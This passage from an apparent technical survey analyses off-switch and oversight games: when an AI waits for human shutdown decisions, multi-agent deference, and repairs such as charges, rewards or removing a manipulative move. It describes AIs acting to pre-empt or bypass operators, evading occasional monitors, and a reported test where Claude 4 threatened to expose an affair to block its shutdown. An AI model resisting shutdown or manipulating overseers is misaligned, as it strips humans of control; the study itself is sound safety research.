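| Human's error rate | Value of waiting | What the AI does | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | Waits | 0% |
| 5% | 8.5 | Waits | 0.5% |
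| 20% | 7 | Acts | 10% |

If the AI waited for the human with the 20% error rate, a harmful action would go ahead only 2% of the time. The AI acts without waiting because this human would also block a good action 18% of the time.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the AI waits only if the human is no more likely to be wrong than the AI is. An AI that is 99% sure of its action would wait only for a human who makes mistakes at most 1% of the time. An AI that knows u exactly has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance of human error is a reason not to wait. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

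They use logit choice to model human error, so mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive a simple threshold for this case. If the AI's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits exactly when

|μ| ≤ λσ²/2,

where λ is again the human's reliability. If μ is 1 and σ is 2, λ must be at least 0.5. A human at that threshold approves an action worth −2 about 27% of the time. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, cover arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and find that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

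### Learning what the human wants

In the original game, the AI's beliefs about u are given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, have the human first send the AI a list of choices between pairs of options, from which the AI estimates the human's utility. They solve for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is optimal given their beliefs, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. As in the original game, an uncertain AI always does best to defer to a rational human, while deferring to a human whose choices are noisy is never best for an AI that is certain.

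Whether an AI defers also depends on the type of estimate it uses. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, an AI that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, because it treated the estimate as exact. If communication carries a penalty, an AI that is certain won't defer even to a rational human, because it would incur the penalty without learning anything.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who can't tell two options apart when their values are close. The human selects both, and the model subtracts a small penalty for the imprecise answer. An AI that knows the human's utility will not defer over such a pair. A sequel, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), shows that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare makes them look irrational, because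 they may choose differently next time. The usual way of collecting preferences for training chatbots forces such choices, so an AI trained on those preferences could underestimate how reliable people are, which would weaken its reason to defer.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An AI can have reason to bypass the switch even when the human is rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) keep the shared payoff and the rational human but let each player see only part of the situation. They look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

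In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff that the human and the AI each receive if the code runs. If it doesn't run, both receive 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
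| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. Under the best pair of policies, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits when the code is modern, and the human again approves only on version 2.0, which raises the average payoff to 1.75.

This game has 36 profiles of deterministic strategies, and checking them by hand gives seven Nash equilibria. If any negative payoff counts as a fault, the halting requirement holds in only one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the AI discards modern code without asking and asks about legacy code, which the human approves only on version 1.0. Its average payoff is only 0.75. The best equilibrium fails the requirement because legacy code runs on version 2.0. If only the crash, which has a payoff of −5, counts as a fault,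 four equilibria pass, including the best one. Under either definition, the answer is yes for E-Nash and no for A-Nash.

An AI that always waited would prevent no more faults than the best policy, because the human would still approve legacy code on version 2.0. In this game, leaving the switch usable prevents some good actions but no additional harmful ones.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the AI knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits for the human's decision. If the AI knows everything the human knows, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the AI wait less.

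| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best policy is for the AI always to wait and for the human to approve only on version 2.0. No harmful code runs, so the system passes verification. If the human sees the full version number, the AI does better to run type A without asking and wait only for type B, so the human can infer the type from the request. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but type A code now runs on version 1.1, where it does harm, so giving the human more information makes the system fail verification.

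Garber and colleagues found similar effects for a human who decides as if the AI's request carried no information. For such a human, extra information can even lower the shared payoff, which could give the AI a reason to withhold that information.

### Several AI systems

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two AI systems that can each act or ask a human for guidance. The human follows a fixed rule and makes the right choice with probability p. The paper calls the system corrigible if it has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both AIs ask. This is stricter than A-Nash, because a game with no equilibrium doesn't qualify.

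When each AI has a best action regardless of what the other does, both are more willing to ask the human if the human is more reliable. When the AIs may instead be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action depends on the other player, in some cases an AI asks more often as the human becomes less reliable. In a second setting, one AI defends against an adversary. The defender asks whenever it is unsure about the relevant payoffs if the human is always right, but never strictly prefers to ask if the human answers at random.

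Agrawal and colleagues examine whether AIs that would each defer to a human alone also defer as a group. A group counts as corrigible if it is a Nash equilibrium for all the AIs to wait, and no AI in any deterministic equilibrium would rather act or switch itself off than wait. The human knows the true payoffs but makes logit errors. When the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, the group defers if each AI would defer alone.

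This can fail when the values are combined in other ways. In one example, two AIs each control an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both run, the total value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. With λ = 1, an AI acting alone waits if the expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5, so each would wait.

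Now suppose the second AI launches its campaign. Adding the first campaign changes the total by 0.4 times the difference between the two values. For the first AI, this change has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the threshold for waiting falls to 0.16. The first AI therefore launches too, partly to prevent the manager from choosing to run only the other campaign. The second AI reasons the same way, and the only deterministic equilibrium has both launching without asking. This result depends on human error, because waiting would never make an AI worse off if the manager always picked the best available option.

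### Deference that doesn't depend on the human

All these AIs defer because they expect the human's decision to be useful. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead makes deference a goal in itself. The AI's utility has five layers: deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain in the task can make up for a failure to defer.

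Nayebi proves that an AI maximising this utility always waits in a one-round game with partial information, however error-prone the human is and whatever each side knows. The proof needs no assumption about the human because the top layer directly rewards waiting and penalises acting. If a developer has to learn the layers from data, the chance of failure in one round is at most a constant times the learning and planning errors.

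This determines what the AI does, but the human may still approve harmful actions. Nayebi proves that an AI can meet the one-round conditions for corrigibility and still leave the human worse off on average. To rule this out, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution, two of the conditions in Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability. Nayebi therefore assumes that the human switches the AI off when that is better, which is what a halting check is supposed to establish.

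### Whether the human uses the switch

Most off-switch games are about whether the AI leaves the switch usable, but the halting requirement is met only if the human also uses it. The table shows what the human does in each model after the AI waits or asks.

| Game | Assumption about the human | Solution concept | Does the human stop every harmful action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, basic version | Rational and knows the action's value | AI's best response to the human's policy | Yes |
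| Benavoli and colleagues | Rational, noisy or unable to tell close options apart | Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Only if rational |
| Garber and colleagues | Rational but partly informed | Best pair of policies | Not always |
| Dable-Heath and colleagues | Right with probability p | Unique Nash equilibrium | Only if p is 1 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Knows the payoffs but makes logit errors | All deterministic Nash equilibria | Not always |
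| Nayebi | Any error rate | AI's optimal policy | Only if vigilant and well informed |

Two later models let the human decide whether to pay attention. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the AI chooses at every step between acting and asking, and the human simultaneously chooses between trusting and overseeing. The human can correct the AI only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati assume a potential game, in which a single function tracks what either player gains when only that player changes strategy. They prove that, under this assumption and if asking is a burden for the AI, the human is no worse off whenever the AI benefits from acting more independently.

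The fault game is not a potential game, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. In a potential game, if players change their strategies one at a time and end up where they started, the gains to whoever makes each change must add up to zero. In the fault game, one such series starts with the AI playing p and the human planning to halt after either move. The human changes the plan for m to "continue" (0), the AI switches to m (+1), the human changes the plan back (−2), and the AI returns to p (0), for a total of −1.

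Overman and Bayati also prove that, with a shared reward that penalises harm, asking and overseeing, some safe pair of policies uses the least oversight. Neither player gains by switching to another policy that keeps the pair safe. But A-Nash would fail whenever the underlying AI is unsafe, because never asking and always trusting is an equilibrium, much like the one in which neither of two operators presses their button. Overseeing achieves nothing if the AI never asks, and asking achieves nothing if the human always trusts.

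In experiments, players that learned separately found safe behaviour. In a grid world, the AI learned to ask and the human learned to oversee when the AI was near lava, and the safety violations stopped. The approach also reduced violations in a test with software tools, but language models played both the AI and the human, so the result doesn't show how people would behave.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) has the clearest case of an unused switch. A warehouse robot proposes a fast way of fetching an item. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket will give way, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance of danger at 30%. A dangerous attempt is worth −840 on average and a safe one 430, so the operator expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot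 doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall.

The robot and the operator want the same thing, and the operator makes no random errors. The failure comes from the assumption that the operator ignores what a request implies. If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, they would stop the robot. Without understanding this, they would stop it only if they already thought the chance of danger was above 34%. In the reporting game, by contrast, reports were uninformative because the AI wanted to keep running.

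None of these games has a move like m in the fault game, which penalizes the human for using the switch. AI systems have made such moves in tests. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The supervisor could still have shut the model down, but the threat gave them a reason not to.

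### The state of applied work

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a rational-verification tool, such as EVE or PRISM-games, on a model of people shutting down an AI system. The closest work is by Dable-Heath and colleagues, who used Gambit, a general program for computing Nash equilibria, to find when their two AIs would ask for supervision. They didn't check a temporal formula, and they took the human's behaviour as an input, so their calculation could not predict whether a person would use the switch.

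Earlier applications were in other fields. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* mentions protocols for fair exchange, protocols that prevent people from denying messages they have sent, and planning for self-driving cars among human drivers, and notes that each used methods specific to its own problem.

The size of the games can't explain the gap, since the file-deletion example is small enough to check by hand. The numbers in the file-deletion, advertising and warehouse examples are all invented. Realistic payoffs would be harder to obtain, because a study of a real system would need evidence of how often its operators approve harmful actions and what they lose by halting it.

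## Changing incentives when the check fails

When the fault game fails A-Nash, the counterexample might be the equilibrium in which the AI plays m and the human would continue after either move. An analyst then has to decide whether the failure comes from the system, the model of the human's preferences or the choice of equilibrium, because each requires a different response.

### Reading a failure

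Engineers can use the run to test the model of the system by trying to reproduce "m, then continue" on the real system, as they would with an ordinary counterexample. If the AI can't take over the task in the way m assumes, or if the model leaves out a second person who could halt the AI, they should correct the model and run the check again.

If the run is possible, the analyst can look at the decision where the human could still have halted the system. The human continues after m because continuing yields −2 and halting yields −4, so the failure is real unless the model overstates the loss from halting, relative to continuing, by more than 2.

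The last step is to examine what the players would do away from the run. An analyst might dismiss this equilibrium as unrealistic because the human plans to continue after p, which would lose them 10. But the fault game has a second bad equilibrium, in which the human would halt after p and continue after m, a plan that is sensible throughout. A tool that stops at its first counterexample may not report the second, so an analyst who dismisses a counterexample should search for another.

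New incentives aren't always the natural response to a failed check. If two operators both want the system to halt but neither presses their button, they may only need a reliable way to talk to each other.

### Equilibrium design

If the failure is real and comes from what the players want, someone can try to change their payoffs. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) introduced a formal version of this problem. An outsider, called the principal, can't change the game's states or moves but can pay the players extra rewards from a limited budget. The principal wants the resulting equilibria to satisfy a temporal formula φ.

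The players have mean-payoff goals, and player i receives a whole-number reward wᵢ(s) at every step spent in state s. A reward scheme κ raises this to wᵢ(s) + κᵢ(s), where κᵢ(s) is zero or a positive whole number. The sum of κᵢ(s) over all players and states must not exceed the budget β. The problem has two versions:

- **Weak implementation**: is there a scheme within the budget such that φ holds in at least one Nash equilibrium of the new game?
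- **Strong implementation**: is there a scheme within the budget such that the new game has a Nash equilibrium, and φ holds in every one?

Weak implementation means finding a scheme that passes E-Nash. A safety claim needs strong implementation, which requires the scheme to pass both A-Nash and Non-Emptiness, so a repair can't succeed by leaving the game with no equilibria.

For the halting requirement, the fault game needs no budget for weak implementation, because it already has a safe equilibrium. Strong implementation needs a budget of 3. With two players and seven states, there are 680 schemes within that budget, and only two of them work. One pays the human 3 per step in the state reached when the AI plays m and the human halts. The other pays the AI 2 per step after p and a halt, and 1 per step after p and continuing. This last payment is necessary even though a rational human never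 continues after p. Without it, the AI would get 1 from either p or m if the human would continue after both, so that equilibrium would remain.

An algorithm can guess a scheme and the strategies for punishing players who deviate, then search the resulting game for a suitable run. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) gives the following results.

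| | φ in LTL | φ in GR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak implementation | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Strong implementation | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

A problem is in Σ₂ᴾ if its yes answers have short proofs that can be checked with instant answers to NP questions. Strong implementation reaches this class because it requires finding a scheme and then ruling out every bad equilibrium the scheme might leave. For LTL properties, finding a repair is in the same complexity class as checking the original game with mean-payoff goals. The lower complexity in the GR(1) column also applies to the halting requirement, given the extra bit of memory for unresolved faults.

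### Two repairs of the fault game

These schemes can only add rewards, but a regulator or developer might prefer to impose a charge. The table compares a charge of 2 on the AI for choosing m with a reward of 3 to the human for halting after m. Each cell lists the human's payoff, then the AI's.

| Human's strategy | AI's move | Charge of 2 on the AI | Reward of 3 to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt after either move | p | (0, 0). Nash equilibrium: halts | (0, 0). Nash equilibrium: halts |
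| Halt after either move | m | (−4, −2). Either would gain by changing | (−1, 0). Nash equilibrium: halts |
| Halt after p, continue after m | p | (0, 0). Nash equilibrium: halts | (0, 0). The AI would gain by playing m |
| Halt after p, continue after m | m | (−2, −1). The AI would gain by playing p | (−2, 1). The human would gain by halting |
| Continue after p, halt after m | p | (−10, 1). The human would gain by halting | (−10, 1). The human would gain by halting |
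| Continue after p, halt after m | m | (−4, −2). Either would gain by changing | (−1, 0). The AI would gain by playing p |
| Continue after either move | p | (−10, 1). The human would gain by halting | (−10, 1). The human would gain by halting |
| Continue after either move | m | (−2, −1). The AI would gain by playing p | (−2, 1). The human would gain by halting |

Each repair leaves two Nash equilibria, and the system halts in both. Any charge above 1 or any reward above 2 has the same effect. A charge of 0.5 would remove the bad equilibrium in which the human continues after either move, but not the other bad one, so an engineer who repaired only the first counterexample could stop too early. A charge of exactly 1 isn't enough, because the AI would be indifferent between m and p. With a reward of exactly 2, the human would be indifferent between halting and continuing after m, and both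 bad equilibria would remain.

The repairs differ in how the AI acts before the halt. The charge makes it play p, but the reward leaves it indifferent, so it may still play m and make the human dependent. The human then ends up with −1 instead of 0. The reward doesn't have to be money. A backup service that cut the human's loss from halting by 3 would change the payoffs in the same way and also make the human less dependent on the AI.

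### Static and history-dependent taxes

Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, study taxes directly. Each player's first priority is to achieve an LTL goal, and its second is to keep its long-run average costs down. A static tax depends only on the current state and the players' actions. A dynamic tax also depends on what has happened so far, which a finite-state machine tracks.

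Static taxes are enough if the principal wants φ to hold in at least one equilibrium. The principal can raise everyone's costs to the same level, so that costs no longer influence anyone, and then solve E-Nash for the players' goals alone.

Dynamic taxes are strictly more powerful than static ones for making φ hold in every equilibrium. Hyland and colleagues prove this with a game in which two players want to keep returning to either of two states, while the principal wants them never to enter one of these, or a third state. The players could enter a forbidden state a few times and then stop. A static tax on those visits, however large, has no effect on a long-run average. A dynamic tax can depend on past visits and keep charging the players forever, which gives at least one of them a reason to avoid the forbidden states. *Incentive design for rational agents* (2024) also finds dynamic schemes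 more powerful, in a model where players maximise numerical utilities.

The AI in the fault game plays m only once, so under a mean-payoff goal a single charge for m would not change its average payoff. The charge of 2 must apply at every later step. A static tax can do this because the final states after m differ from those after p. If an AI could interfere once and then return to a state it could also have reached without interfering, the tax would need memory.

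Reward schemes can use memory too. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) gives an example in which a robot can make a delivery by either of two routes, and the designer wants it to avoid the one under maintenance. A scheme that records the route can reward only deliveries by the other route. A reward of 1 per delivery gives the designer an average of 2/3 per step, and a reward of 1 for every two deliveries gives 5/6. Making rewards rarer always improves the designer's average, so no finite scheme is optimal. Rare rewards work here because the robot responds to any increase in its long-run average, however small. A human operator would probably respond less to a bonus for every thousandth correct halt.

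### When no charge is large enough

In Hyland and colleagues' model, no tax, however large, can make a player give up its own goal. This is a serious limit in the version of the fault game used earlier to demonstrate EVE, where both players have dichotomous goals. Suppose the AI plays m and the human would halt only after p. The AI is then never halted and the human is neither harmed nor stranded, so both achieve their goals. The AI would fail by switching to p, and the human would fail by halting, so no tax on either player removes this equilibrium.

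Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, calls equilibria that no static tax can eliminate "hard" and the rest "soft". The other bad equilibrium, in which the human would continue after either move, is soft. The AI would keep running after p as well, so a tax on m would make it switch to p. The charge of 2 works in the original fault game only because continuing to run is worth no more than 1 to the AI. If it were worth 5, m would still give the AI 3 after the charge, and the system would fail.

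It is also unclear what charging an AI would mean. For a trained model, the closest equivalent is probably a penalty during training, which might not teach the model to avoid m. The fixed-policy check is more suitable after training, because it tests the resulting policy without assuming that the penalty worked.

Someone must also detect m to impose the charge. Hyland compares such problems to hiring a cleaner whose work the employer can inspect only occasionally, which gives the cleaner a reason to tidy up just before inspections. Suppose a monitor flags m with probability d and wrongly flags p with probability f, and the AI is charged c for each flag. The AI prefers p only if c is above 1/(d − f). If d is 0.3 and f is 0.1, the charge must be above 5, and if the monitor can't distinguish m from p, no charge is enough. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026)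 calls for research on this problem, including audits triggered by unusual behaviour and ways to make AI agents reveal hidden capabilities.

### Rewards and needless halts

Rewarding people for halting a system can make them halt it too often. The fault game can't show this because it always contains a fault, but the warning-light example can. When the light is green, continuing is worth 0.45 on average, so a reward of more than 0.45 for any halt would make the human halt, even though only 5% of systems with a green light are faulty. The requirement G(fault → F halted) would still be met, because it applies only to faulty systems.

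The specification therefore needs a second formula, such as G ¬needless, where "needless" marks a halt without a fault. When faults are hidden, nobody can avoid every needless halt, so the second requirement should limit how often needless halts happen. The principal could also give the reward only after an investigation confirms a fault. On green, a reward of 3 would then add only 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 to the value of halting, and the human would continue. They would halt only if the reward were above 9.

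A large reward can also make dependence attractive. If the reward for halting after m were more than 4, the human would end up with more than the 0 they get from halting after p. A human who could influence the AI's first move would then have a reason to encourage m.

### Repairs under a different model

Gutierrez and colleagues assume that the principal knows the whole game, including everyone's payoffs. The table shows how the two repairs of the fault game perform when one part of the model is wrong. In the last row, the AI also has a move c, which changes the human's preferences so that the human no longer minds the fault.

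| What is really true | Charge of 2 for m | Reward of 3 for halting after m |
|---|---|---|
| Halting after m is worth −6 to the human, not −4 | Works: the AI still plays p | Fails: halting gives −3, so the human continues |
| Running is worth 5 to the AI, not 1 | Fails: the AI plays m | Works: the human halts after either move |
| The human makes logit errors, with λ = 1 | The human halts after more than 99.9% of faults | The AI plays m, and the human halts after only 73% of faults |
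| The AI can also play c | Fails: the AI plays c | Fails: the AI plays c |

The charge works however the human responds to m, because m gives the AI less than p in every case. The reward works whatever the AI's goal is, and with it the system passes even the fixed-policy check that leaves the AI free to choose p or m. The charge doesn't affect that check, which ignores the AI's payoffs. An engineer who is unsure about both players could use both repairs, although neither helps against c.

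### Removing the manipulative action

The developer could instead remove m from the design, for example by preventing the AI from taking over a task unless staff can still do it without the AI. The AI can then only play p, and a rational human halts. This result doesn't depend on the AI's goals or on how much the human would have lost after m. An ordinary model checker can confirm that m has been removed by checking that G ¬dependent holds on every run, where "dependent" is true after m.

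Hyland and colleagues distinguish norms that disable actions from taxes that only discourage them. Najib and Perelli argue that incentives are useful where nobody can enforce a norm, and give the example of road pricing in London's Ultra Low Emission Zone. A developer can disable a tool or limit permissions, but can't easily block every manipulative sentence from a system that talks to people. Disabling an action may also lose something useful, since an AI that takes over a task completely may do it better.

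Removing m is the safer repair if the developer can enforce the removal and the loss is acceptable, because it needs fewer assumptions about what anyone wants. Incentives are better kept for manipulative actions that the design can't exclude. Either way, the engineer should run the whole check again, because both repairs can create new equilibria. A new payment can make a bad combination of strategies stable, and so can removing an action if the chance to use that action was some player's only reason to abandon the combination.
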